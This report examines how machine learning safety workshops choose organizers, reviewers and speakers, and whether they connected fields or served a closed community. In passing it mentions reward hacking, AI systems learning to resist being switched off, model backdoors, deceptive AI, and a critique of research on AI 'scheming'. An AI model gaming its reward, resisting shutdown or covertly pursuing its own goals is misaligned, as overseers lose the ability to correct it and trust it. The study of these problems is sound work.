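# Who organizes machine learning safety workshops: academics, industry lab staff and safety nonprofits

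## How a machine learning workshop gets its organizers, reviewers and speakers

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, including both current systems and the much more capable ones that researchers expect later. People in the field have run workshops on it at the main machine learning conferences since 2015. The organizers include university academics, members of research groups at companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and staff of charities such as the Center for AI Safety. Supporters say the workshops connected safety research to the rest of machine learning. Critics say they served a small community whose members already knew each other, or that companies had too much influence over them. All of these views rely on lists of organizers, reviewers and speakers, and the rules for selecting these people affect who appears on the lists.

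### The workshop and the main conference

Machine learning has three large general conferences: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, known as NIPS until 2018), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Their main programmes consist mostly of finished papers. At NeurIPS, authors submit their papers anonymously, reviewers judge them, and area chairs and senior area chairs oversee the reviewers. NeurIPS submissions grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

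A workshop is much smaller than the main conference and normally follows it, with a single day of talks, posters and panel discussions. Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* as an "informal, dynamic venue for discussion of work in progress". The idea has hardly changed since NIPS (2015) invited proposals for an "informal forum". NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, meaning they are not published in the proceedings, so authors can usually submit a fuller version to a conference or journal later.

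Workshop papers are also easier to get accepted. McAllister writes in *Workshop organization guide* that workshops typically accept 50–90% of submissions, and that some check little more than whether a paper has content and fits the topic. NeurIPS chairs do not want workshops to present work already published at a machine learning conference, but practice varies. In *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop called for research on the inner workings of neural networks and welcomed papers that the main conference had already accepted.

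The most important difference for who shapes safety research is that the few people who propose a workshop control it, whereas the main conference applies one review process to thousands of papers.

### From proposal to programme

McAllister, who has run a NeurIPS workshop on autonomous driving, advises a lead organizer to start forming the organizing committee four to six weeks before the proposal deadline, with four to six colleagues from a range of institutions. McAllister also advises inviting speakers about a month before the deadline, because a proposal does better if the workshop looks ready to run, with a timetable, a website and confirmed speakers. The organizers have therefore largely settled the speaker list before anyone at the conference reads the proposal. They choose people they know of or can reach, and McAllister lists a wide network as one of the things an experienced organizer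 brings to the team.

The proposal then goes to the workshop chairs, a few researchers who run the selection for that year's conference. At NeurIPS and ICLR, the chairs recruit reviewers to assess the proposals, but the chairs make the final decisions themselves, by consensus and judgment. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 reviewers and got 353. Neu and Paquette (2026) explain in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they handled all 247 ICML proposals themselves, without reviewers. They divided the proposals between them for a first reading, which left about 70. They then reread those, compared proposals on similar topics and settled the last places over several video calls, relying in part on their "personal taste as scientists".

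Company staff also help choose which workshops are accepted. One of the four ICLR 2026 workshop chairs worked at Google DeepMind, and ICLR lists one chair from Google DeepMind and one from Microsoft Research for 2027. *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals* (Araujo, Dieng and colleagues) bars chairs and proposal reviewers from influencing the decision on any workshop with an organizer from their own organization, which for a large corporation includes staff anywhere in the world. NeurIPS has the same rule.

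Once the chairs approve a workshop, its organizers write the call for papers and recruit the program committee, which reviews the submissions. McAllister suggests asking people who wrote or reviewed papers for similar workshops in earlier years. This is an obvious way to find competent reviewers, but it can also keep the same group reviewing its own members' work. McAllister aims for three reviews per paper. A paper gets in if all three reviewers recommend it, probably gets in if two do, and stays out if none do. If only one does, the organizers read the reviews closely and decide for themselves, and McAllister encourages them to disregard a rejection based on thin experimental results when the idea is new and on topic.

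The organizers therefore have the most control over a workshop's content. They decide nearly everything, including the subject, the reviewers and the speakers. The workshop chairs decide whether the workshop happens at all, but have little influence on its programme afterwards. A reviewer influences the decisions on perhaps three papers. An invited speaker talks for 30 to 45 minutes and has no say in which papers are accepted.

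At NeurIPS and ICLR, organizers cannot give talks at their own workshop and should not assess submissions from their own organization. The *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) is stricter, and also bars organizers and anyone with a personal conflict of interest, such as an organizer's doctoral student or postdoc, from submitting papers to the workshop. Both conferences generally expect speakers to be diverse, but neither's guidance stops an organizer at a company from inviting a colleague there to speak. Outside funders could also influence who speaks. NeurIPS pays no travel costs for organizers or speakers, and the call notes that some workshops have found outside funding to bring speakers in.

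### What the chairs ask of a team

NeurIPS 2022 included a Workshop on Machine Learning Safety. That year, *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2022* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) asked for up to three pages on the workshop and up to two on its organizers. The organizer pages had to give each person's name, affiliation, research interests, expertise, experience of running events and any other workshop they were proposing at the same time. They also had to list the program committee and mark who had already agreed to serve. The workshop pages had to name the invited speakers and describe the team's efforts to make organizers and speakers demographically diverse. If the workshop belonged to a series, the team was to include people who had not organized it before.

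The same chairs saw no reason for more than five or six organizers, and suspected that some large committees contained people "added just for an appearance of diversity". They wrote that a lack of diversity could get a proposal rejected, and gave as a bad example a list of organizers who had all recently graduated from one institution. Still, Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*, report that 63 of 106 proposals were accepted, or 59%, a high rate by later standards.

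Over the years the chairs became more explicit about wanting a diversity of employers. NIPS (2018) scored proposals out of 34 points, with up to 5 for the diversity of organizers and speakers. The organizers' experience could add or subtract 4. NeurIPS (2019) listed affiliations among the kinds of diversity it expected. By 2026 Zamzmi and colleagues had made diversity of "organization types" part of the selection criteria and recommended teams with varied backgrounds, "bridging academia and industry".

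ICML's 2026 call is less specific, listing diversity in the organizing team as a criterion without mentioning employers. It sets no limit on how many proposals one person may join, but organizers must disclose any others they have joined, and the chairs discourage joining many. ICLR (2026) says its chairs also looked at the programme as a whole and tried to avoid heavy repetition of topics, speakers and organizers across workshops.

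| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proposals | 454 | 247 | 135 |
| Accepted | 102 (22%) | 44 (18%) | 40 (30%) |
| Who judged them | 353 reviewers, then six chairs | two chairs | 74 reviewers, then four chairs |
| Maximum organizers | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Proposals per organizer | 2 | no limit; must disclose | 2 |
| Proposals per invited speaker | no limit given | no limit given | 2 |
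| Mixed employers | "organization types" a criterion | not mentioned | diverse affiliations expected |
| Workshops in a series | should add new organizers | first or second editions favoured | should add new organizers |
| Sources | NeurIPS; Zamzmi and colleagues | Neu and Paquette; ICML | ICLR; Araujo and colleagues |

The limits on committee size and on proposals per organizer were new at NeurIPS in 2026 and were broken in five cases. ICLR has tightened its own rules for 2027. Advisers and student volunteers now count toward the limit of eight, and each team must nominate at least one mid-career or senior researcher from outside the team to help review proposals. None of the three conferences sets a quota for any type of employer or mentions safety charities.

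### How the rules can mix a committee by themselves

Suppose 200 teams apply, half of them drawn from universities alone and half from a mixture of universities and companies. The chairs accept 25 of the mixed teams and 15 of the others. Mixed teams then make up 62.5% of the programme although they were 50% of the applicants, and nobody in the field has changed whom they work with. (The numbers are invented, since the conferences do not publish acceptance rates by type of team.)

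Applicants also know what the chairs want. McAllister recommends quantifying the diversity of a team and its speakers, and gives the example of a speaker list with three people from industry. A university group that wants to look mixed needs only one or two willing acquaintances at a company, since one recruit on a committee of six raises the company share from zero to 17%. Roughly one proposal in five succeeds at NeurIPS and ICML, so teams probably don't ignore such an easy improvement. Some of those recruits will do real work, but others may not. McAllister estimates that in any workshop listing ten or more organizers, half give no help.

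Turnover has the same problem. A team that adds newcomers to follow the guidance will look more open than last year's, even if the newcomers are the old organizers' students. But all three conferences also give credit for experience or expertise, which favours people who have organized before. A conference's rules apply to all its workshops, so if committees for safety workshops and, say, robot learning workshops both became more mixed, the rules would be a likelier explanation than anything particular to safety.

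### Which workshops and employers count

The committee counts below include workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR whose descriptions give safety, alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend) or reliability as the main subject. The counts rely on descriptions because titles are a poor guide. ICML's chairs tell applicants that "AI Safety" as a topic is unlikely to make a proposal stand out, which gives organizers a reason to choose something narrower. The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild is included because its description for ICML is about the safety and security problems of AI systems that act on their own. The counts leave out the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop because its call is for interpretability research in general, though safety researchers may well attend. Any such criterion is a little arbitrary, and this one excludes workshops where safety is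 one theme among several.

This report separately covers the safety workshops at AAAI and IJCAI, two broader AI conferences, because their organizers follow different rules. Under IJCAI's 2022 *CALL FOR WORKSHOP PROPOSALS*, for example, a committee should have two to four members who do not all work at the same institution. Two professors from different universities would meet this requirement without anyone from a company or nonprofit.

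Each organizer counts under the employer that the workshop's page gives at the time:

- A university, which includes students and postdocs. A university safety centre, meaning a unit devoted to risks from AI or other catastrophic risks, counts here too but carries a separate mark, because its staff may have more in common with a safety charity than with the computer science department next door.
- An industry lab, meaning a company's AI research group.
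- A safety nonprofit, meaning an independent charity or institute whose main purpose is to reduce risks from AI.
- A government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government.
- Any other employer, for example a charity with a different main purpose.

People with two posts are harder to classify. The 2019 NeurIPS list of proposal reviewers has Honglak Lee at "University of Michigan and Google" and Doina Precup at "McGill and DeepMind". Someone whose two employers are of different types counts as half a person under each. A student who has done a company internship counts under the university unless the workshop page gives the company. These counting rules are narrower than the conflict rule for main-conference papers, where NeurIPS (2026) requires people to declare every affiliation of the past three years, down to consulting for 20% of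 their time. They will also tend to give lower company figures than one published count of organizers, which counts everyone with any link to a company.

The affiliation share is the percentage of committee members whose listed employer is of a given type. Take a committee with three university academics, one person from an industry lab, one from a safety nonprofit and one professor who also works at Google. The professor counts as half university and half industry, so the university share is 3.5 out of 6, or 58%, the industry share is 25% and the nonprofit share is 17%. In a committee this small, one person can change a share by about 17 percentage points, so a difference of one person between two years means very little.

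Carry-over is the share of a committee's members who served on an earlier committee in the sample. It is zero for the first committee, which has no predecessors in the sample, and it tends to rise as the pool of past organizers grows.

A workshop is a bridge if it brings together people who do not otherwise work together, and an enclave if it draws its organizers, reviewers, speakers and authors mostly from one group whose members already have ties to each other. The organizers of one 2026 workshop at ICML say they want to connect the AI safety community with people working on policy and societal good, but whether they did depends on who came. Co-authorship records are better than committee lists at showing whether people already have ties. A professor, a DeepMind researcher and a charity's director may have written papers together for years, in which case their committee counts as mixed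 but is still part of an enclave. Four academics from four universities, on the other hand, may never have met.

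## The view that the workshops connected safety research to machine learning

Organizers of safety workshops have said for about a decade that the workshops connect safety research to machine learning. They argue that safety research needs far more people than the safety community has, and that many people with the right skills already attend machine learning conferences. Organizers have changed their minds about whom to connect and how openly to discuss existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

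### A place inside the field

The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) co-sponsored the workshop Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild at NIPS 2016. CSER said it supported such events because they "embed safety in the wider field" and give safety researchers somewhere to publish. It also credited the workshop, which had 29 papers, with encouraging leading AI researchers to publish on safety.

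CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) repeats both reasons, almost word for word, for an event the centre co-organized at AAAI. A team from IBM Research won the best paper award there for a way of detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers an attacker plants in a model. The speakers came from IBM, Google Brain, Imperial College London and DARPA, the US military's research agency, so the workshop reached people outside the existential risk community. It is unclear whether it changed what they worked on, since the IBM team might well have written the same paper anyway.

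The promise of a place to publish meant less at NeurIPS, because its workshop papers are non-archival. Authors got feedback and an audience, which could still matter to someone whose topic looked odd to main-conference reviewers. Ten years later, Soder and Wei also cited the need for a venue to justify their ICML 2026 workshop on technical tools for governing AI, writing in *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* that the field lacks "a consistent, dedicated venue".

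### Near-term and long-term safety in one programme

Krakovna (2019) writes in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that one of the main goals of that year's Safe Machine Learning workshop was to bring together researchers who study current systems (near-term safety) and those who study more capable systems expected later (long-term safety). Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, was one of the organizers.

The workshop had three headings, each with room for both groups:

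- Specification means defining what a system is for. Researchers who study bias in hiring or lending software fit here, and so do those who study reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the intended task.
- Robustness means withstanding disturbances. It covers mathematical proofs that a system has some property, and also safe exploration, the problem of letting a system learn by trial and error without a catastrophic mistake.
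- Assurance means monitoring and controlling a system. The privacy of training data comes under this heading, as does interruptibility, meaning whether people can switch a system off without it learning to resist.

Each heading had one invited talk and one talk by an author. Under specification, Dylan Hadfield-Menell spoke on getting systems to learn human values. Under robustness, Ian Goodfellow spoke on defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Attendees who came for one of these subjects and stayed all day also heard about the other.

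The official description of ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* workshop lists reinforcement learning, formal verification, value alignment, fairness and security as the fields the organizers wanted represented. They also hoped to persuade ICLR's ordinary attendees that a good effect on society "does not come for free". The workshop was therefore partly an attempt to recruit people who did not think of themselves as safety researchers.

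A panel discussed where the two kinds of safety overlap. Panellists thought better interpretability would help with every safety problem. They also argued that a system that games its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for its reward function, so work on adversarial robustness could help with alignment. One caution was that similar problems may not have similar solutions, because a fix for today's systems may not be general enough for alignment. Krakovna put attendance at around 100, but did not say how many came from each community or whether any of them went on to work together. Most of the accepted papers were on near-term problems.

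### Hendrycks's case for a much larger field

Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley and later head of the Center for AI Safety, made the most ambitious version of the argument in 2021. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sorted the field's open problems into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which means using machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, such as cyberattacks. The four authors worked at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI. They listed twelve problems and marked each as reducing both some near-term risk and some future risk. Their suggested strategy included building a research community and forming partnerships among universities, industry and government.

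Hendrycks explained the paper's rationale in the Alignment Newsletter, which summarizes alignment research. He argued that its problems would need thousands of researchers, so the main discussion of safety could not stay within "the relatively small EA community". Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has funded much of the work on existential risk. Hendrycks wanted over a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety.

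Hendrycks thought that research agendas exclusively about AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general abilities, would not attract enough people in time, because most academics would not consider them. In Hendrycks's view, researchers who had not taken up existing risks would be even harder to interest in unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks therefore proposed to win researchers over with interesting problems and prestige rather than philosophical arguments about alignment. The alignment community would also have to stop sneering at people whose work was useful for both near-term and long-term safety.

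The paper avoids the term "AGI" and mostly leaves existential risk implicit, so as not to put readers off, but in the newsletter Hendrycks connects each problem to existential risk. For example, the paper presents anomaly detection as a way to warn a system's operators about hazards or misuse, while the newsletter presents it as an indispensable tool against deceptive AI. Leaving the risk implicit is an effective way to recruit, but a reader could have joined the effort without noticing how much the paper's authors worried about extinction.

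The NeurIPS 2022 Workshop on Machine Learning Safety used the paper's four areas as its scope and pointed authors to the paper for an overview. The workshop was more open about existential risk, and its organizers believed it was the first at a top machine learning conference to emphasize the subject and discuss it explicitly. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. To win a prize for explaining this, authors had to engage with existing arguments about the risk or about ways to reduce it.

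The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because authors could put the analysis of existential risk in an appendix and keep the main text as an ordinary paper on a topic such as robustness. Familiar topics still drew people in, and the prize gave them a reason to think about existential risk, which was less familiar. The prize also makes the results harder to interpret, because someone who writes an appendix for a share of $50,000 has not necessarily changed their mind.

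### How a workshop could connect people

Together, these statements imply a three-part mechanism. Respected faculty make the subject legitimate enough that a doctoral student can work on it without looking eccentric. Familiar technical topics then give outsiders something to submit. The outsiders meet safety researchers at panels and poster sessions, and some start working together. Each part could be checked against public records.

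| | Committees | Speakers | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty lend legitimacy | Established professors known for work outside safety | Prominent researchers from other subfields | Submissions from those professors' students and departments |
| Familiar topics draw outsiders | Specialists in areas such as fairness or security alongside alignment researchers | Talks on both near-term and long-term problems | Many authors new to safety, some of whom write on it again |
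| Shared panels start collaborations | Later committees that join people who met at a workshop | Panels that mix the groups | Joint papers by people who had not written together before |

The top row is the easiest to satisfy and provides the weakest evidence, because a professor can lend a name to a committee, give a talk and go back to other work. The middle row is more demanding, and the important part is whether newcomers return. Someone who submits one paper on adversarial examples because the deadline was convenient has added to the workshop's numbers without joining the field. New joint papers would be the best evidence, though the coauthors might have met some other way.

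If a workshop succeeds in starting collaborations, its participants become a connected group, and after a few years they can look just like a group that was closed from the start. Frequent co-authorship among members of a 2024 committee is therefore weak evidence for either view unless we know whether they were already writing together before they met at a workshop.

### Whom organizers want to bring together now

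In 2019 the organizers mostly wanted to connect different kinds of machine learning researcher, but recent organizers have also tried to involve people from other fields. The Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment workshop at ICLR (2025) was meant to help AI researchers collaborate with social scientists and people in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Lisa Soder of the think tank interface co-hosted a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML that year. *Technical infrastructure for AI oversight*, from interface, says the workshop aimed to bring AI researchers together with representatives of governance institutions, because regulators and companies often lack the technical tools to put policies into practice.

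The organizers of ICML's 2026 workshop *Trustworthy AI for Good* say they want to connect three communities: AI safety, AI for social good, and AI policy and governance. They encouraged authors who were unsure whether their paper was in scope to submit it anyway. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems and people, paid for a prize and some authors' travel. NeurIPS has accepted a workshop of the same name, to be held in Paris in December 2026.

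The Agents in the Wild series has widened its invitation over three editions. Song, Wang and colleagues, in *Agents in the Wild*, invited "interdisciplinary researchers and practitioners" to the first edition, at ICLR 2026. It drew 235 submissions, and the organizers anticipated over 800 attendees. The ICML (2026) edition also invited people from both academia and industry, and accepted four-page papers to make it easier for researchers outside the usual conference circuit to join. NeurIPS's *The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild* lists AI, security, systems and policy for the Sydney edition in December.

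The short-paper track is stronger evidence than most of these statements because it changes who can realistically take part. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, is on the speaker lists of both ICML workshops, which fits the idea that respected faculty lend legitimacy. By 2026, however, safety was already a familiar topic at these conferences. None of these recent descriptions mentions a divide between near-term and long-term safety. Perhaps the two communities have merged, or organizers have stopped using the terms.

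### Do the aims show results?

Organizers' stated aims don't show that the workshops connected the two fields. The organizers wrote many of these statements to get a workshop accepted or to attract submissions, and the selection process encourages this kind of language even from teams with no particular interest in connecting fields. Zamzmi and colleagues list community building among the NeurIPS selection criteria for 2026, and ask applicants what risks, "such as fragmentation or missed coordination opportunities", might arise if the workshop did not take place.

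This is a fair objection to the 2025 and 2026 statements, most of which come from proposals, abstracts or calls for papers. It applies less to Krakovna, who wrote after the event and reported the panel's doubts, and to Hendrycks, whose comments were addressed to alignment researchers rather than workshop chairs. Their accounts are good evidence of what they were trying to do, but they can't show that it worked.

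*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the main ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences from 2019 to mid-2026, using a language model to classify each by its title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 1.0% in 2022 and 8.3% in 2026, which is still only about a quarter of the one third Hendrycks aimed for. The comparison is rough because Hendrycks was talking about people rather than papers, and because Hendrycks and colleagues counted as safety some work on truthfulness and reliability that is in a separate category in the 2026 count.

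The same count gives some support to the idea that safety research spread beyond its original community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were connected to a safety organization, training programme or funder on the analysts' list. By 2026 it was 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve, or 16%. The true share is probably a little higher, since they estimate that they missed about a tenth of organizational affiliations, but most of the growth came from papers without such a connection.

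The count is weak evidence that the workshops caused this rise, because it leaves out workshop papers and does not track who attended. The share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%, soon after chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use and gave researchers many new safety problems to study. The chatbots seem a likelier cause than a few one-day workshops.

Even the Center for AI Safety assumed that the 2022 workshop would move each participant's later research only very slightly towards the topics it thought most important. It based this assumption on practitioners' impressions rather than on what participants published before and after. It still rated the workshop as far better value than paying one talented scientist to switch topics for a year, because a workshop costs so little per participant.

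## The view that the workshops served a small, closed community

Critics of AI safety describe a community whose members share funders, friends and reading lists, and often publish for one another. If they are right, such a group could run a workshop that looks open from outside, because a few organizers choose the reviewers and speakers. But these critics mostly studied online forums, funding and research papers, so their findings may not apply to workshop committees.

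### One community with many employers

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton made the main academic case for this view in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. The issue was openly critical. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes the issue's editors as arguing that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology limit what can appear in mainstream computer science publications.

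Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future) have merged into an epistemic community around AI safety. They use the term to mean a community with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

Ahmed described the method on episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*. The work began in 2022 with grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the now disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and with 80,000 Hours, a careers site for effective altruists. Ahmed also presented the research at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, alongside a linked study of how alignment researchers work. The method works well for tracing how people enter the field and where its ideas come from, but it doesn't measure how many safety researchers belong to the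 community or how often they work with outsiders.

The study names four mechanisms that sustain the community. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, summarize Ahmed's explanation of them at a Stanford meeting in November 2023:

- Online community-building includes careers advice and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The Alignment Forum admits only contributors whom its moderators judge to be experts, so it partly takes the place of a journal.
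- Forecasting, on sites such as Metaculus, gives people a reason to expect far more capable AI within decades. It also helps recruit researchers, especially when progress outpaces the forecasts.
- Research papers come largely from company labs and from nonprofits that effective altruists fund, increasingly with academic co-authors.
- Prize competitions encourage people elsewhere in AI to work on safety. Ahmed thought they mattered less than the other three.

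Conference workshops are not on the list, so the study is only indirect evidence about them. There is some overlap, since the NeurIPS 2022 safety workshop also offered prizes. But Valenzuela and Harding also report that much of the community's technical research appears at computer science conferences, where the wider field discusses it. This is evidence against the view that the community's members talk only to each other.

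According to the study, members of the community have spread through companies, universities and policy organizations. People on a workshop committee may therefore have quite different employers but share assumptions that aren't clear from their job titles. Ahmed told Overthink that many people in the community had studied computer science, mathematics or physics, and had read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

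A research community is closed when capable outsiders can't get in, and Ahmed and colleagues did not set out to test that. Shared values and textbooks don't make a community closed, since most research specialties have both.

### Money, careers and acquaintance

The journalist Celia Ford describes closer ties in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (Transformer, 2025). The largest funder she discusses is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grant-maker associated with effective altruism. By the time of the article, it had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to nonprofits, universities and individuals working on advanced AI. Donors with similar views also fund much of the training for new alignment researchers, including MATS, a programme that pairs them with mentors.

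Careers overlap too, and Ford's main example is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it hired people who had worked at Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A committee made up of former colleagues like these could count as mixed.

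Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, as Ford discloses. Ford was therefore criticizing a circle that includes the publication's own backer, so the article is hard to dismiss as an outsider's attack. But it also means that Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the field, helped pay for one of the best-known accounts of the field's insularity.

A shared funder is weak evidence that a committee came from a closed community, because public science agencies support large parts of many disciplines and the researchers they fund may not know one another. Ford's account of hiring is stronger evidence. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Ford that it is much easier to take on someone you already know, because a stranger has to be checked first. The same reasoning would apply to a lead organizer with a few weeks to assemble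 a committee before the proposal deadline, and it could produce a closed group without anyone intending to.

Some readers objected in the comments at Transformer. One called most of the criticism "a few years out of date", saying that training organizations no longer recruited mainly among effective altruists and that one organization was advertising on LinkedIn. The same reader doubted that academia would fare better in a fair comparison. Ford doesn't attempt that comparison, but concedes that academics also date one another and that every field develops silos.

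### Research that outsiders seldom check

Many safety researchers publish first on LessWrong or as preprints, which are papers released before peer review, mainly because it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is far too long for research on the newest models. Ford adds that peer review in computer science is often poor, with overworked academics handing the job to ChatGPT. Skipping it may do less harm than in another science, but it removes one of the few occasions when strangers have to read the work.

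*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, makes the sharpest criticism of what can happen in such a community. It compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Excitement grew until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it.

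Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the scheming literature, including missing control conditions and a reliance on anecdotes. They write that most of the papers come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that expects AGI soon, and they warn of groupthink. As far as they could tell, none of the primary studies they discussed as evidence of scheming had passed formal peer review. They say they want better methods because they take the danger of scheming seriously.

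They do not count authors or measure overlap, so the charge rests on their familiarity with the literature. It also covers only one topic within safety. Their history of ape research is a stronger argument for careful experiments than for bringing in outsiders, because Terrace, who corrected the field by counting properly, was an insider. He had begun as an enthusiast who hoped Nim would one day act as an interpreter in the African jungle.

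Evidence on outside checking in alignment research more broadly is limited. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers in a pilot study and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie was the only coder, and the pilot had no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers. A new paper can also hardly cite a replication of its own results, because nobody has had time to do one.

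Workshops could supply some of the missing scrutiny if their organizers recruited reviewers from outside the community. Otherwise, an accepted paper would look as if outsiders had checked it when they hadn't. Acceptance rates are high, though, so even outside reviewers might not add much scrutiny.

### Who stays away from the conferences

David Krueger, a machine learning professor, tried to persuade safety researchers to publish at conferences. *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) condenses several of these conversations into a short dialogue. The researchers say that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. Krueger replies that people they haven't met might have useful expertise. The researchers concede this but say they don't know how to write machine learning papers. When Krueger suggests learning or hiring help, they say they are too busy and nobody wants to do it.

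Krueger concluded that funders should pay only for work that outsiders can follow. Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that not publishing creates a "moat" around a researcher's work, because anyone interested has to ask the researcher about it and nobody more skilled shows that it is wrong.

The replies were divided. One commenter pointed out that anybody can read the Alignment Forum for free, so it does little to keep outsiders out. Another thought that for some projects, preparing conference papers would cut the amount of research done by half or more. A former neuroscientist in the longer *Publish or perish* thread preferred forum comments to journal review because experts argue in public and answer quickly. But some self-described outsiders complained that forum researchers ignored existing work in relevant fields.

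A footnote in Krueger's post divides AI safety into academics, people at the companies building large models, and everyone else, mainly people around LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and effective altruism. Krueger's complaint is only about the last group, so it doesn't apply to university and company researchers, who organized many of the workshops. Anyone who proposes a workshop at NeurIPS has also chosen to spend months on the kind of venue avoided by the researchers Krueger criticizes.

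The organizers may therefore be among the most outward-looking people in the field. One reply to Krueger said that researchers in computer science departments who worry about existential risk are constantly explaining it to their colleagues. Hendrycks told alignment researchers in 2021 that the main discussion of safety had to move beyond effective altruism.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who spoke at ICLR's 2019 safety workshop, has used a result from alignment theory to argue for wider participation. Valenzuela and Harding describe the argument, which he developed with Simon Zhuang. If a system pursues a goal that leaves out some of the things its user cares about, then under mild assumptions it will eventually sacrifice those things without limit to gain more of the rest. If each thing matters to a different person, the people whose interests the system ignores end up worse off than before, rather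 than merely missing out on the benefits. Audience members replied that the result may fail if the things people care about are not independent of one another. The argument is about developing AI rather than staffing committees, but it suggests that Hadfield-Menell would be unlikely to defend a closed community.

By 2024, posts on the forums themselves were encouraging readers to attend conferences. *You should go to ML conferences* told forum readers that parts of alignment were now completely mainstream, and that about a third of the papers winning best-paper awards at ICML were relevant to alignment. Some readers presumably still needed persuading. A commenter at Transformer later claimed, without giving figures, that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference.

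The workshops could still have served a small, closed community, because an organizer can sincerely want to reach the whole of machine learning and also fill the committee with friends.

### Telling a small field from a closed one

In a small field, the same names can recur on organizing committees by chance, although repeated names are also the most visible sign of a closed circle. If each committee had six members drawn at random from everyone able and willing to serve, the number of members who had served before would depend heavily on the size of that pool.

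| People available | Expected carry-over, second committee | Expected carry-over, fifth committee |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | 59% |
| 100 | 6% | 22% |
| 300 | 2% | 8% |

If 30 people were available to organize, more than half of the fifth committee would be repeat organizers even without favouritism. A small pool is plausible for the early workshops. Ford attributes the field's tight social network partly to its "relatively small talent pool", and Ahmed told Overthink that the community was not that big even in 2022.

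Any measure of carry-over between workshops therefore needs an estimate of the pool of eligible people, and the choice of pool can determine the result. Counting only people the organizers already know will make any closed circle look like a small field, while counting everyone who publishes at NeurIPS will make any specialty look closed. People who published at earlier safety workshops are a sensible compromise, because they know the subject and the organizers know how to reach them.

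The most direct test would follow those authors over time, comparing people who had written papers with a past organizer to people with similar publication records who had not. In a small but open field, both groups should join later committees at about the same rate. If the organizers' co-authors joined far more often, the field would be closed in practice, even if organizers were only choosing people they knew to be reliable. The co-authorship data would have to include newcomers, but *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) drops everyone with a single paper from its author network, which leaves 22% of authors.

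Safety's share of main-conference papers has risen steeply since 2019, so the supply of possible organizers has almost certainly grown too. If names were repeated because organizers were scarce, carry-over should have fallen. If it stayed high, scarcity would be a poor explanation, but the cause could be that conferences reward experienced organizers rather than that the community was closed.

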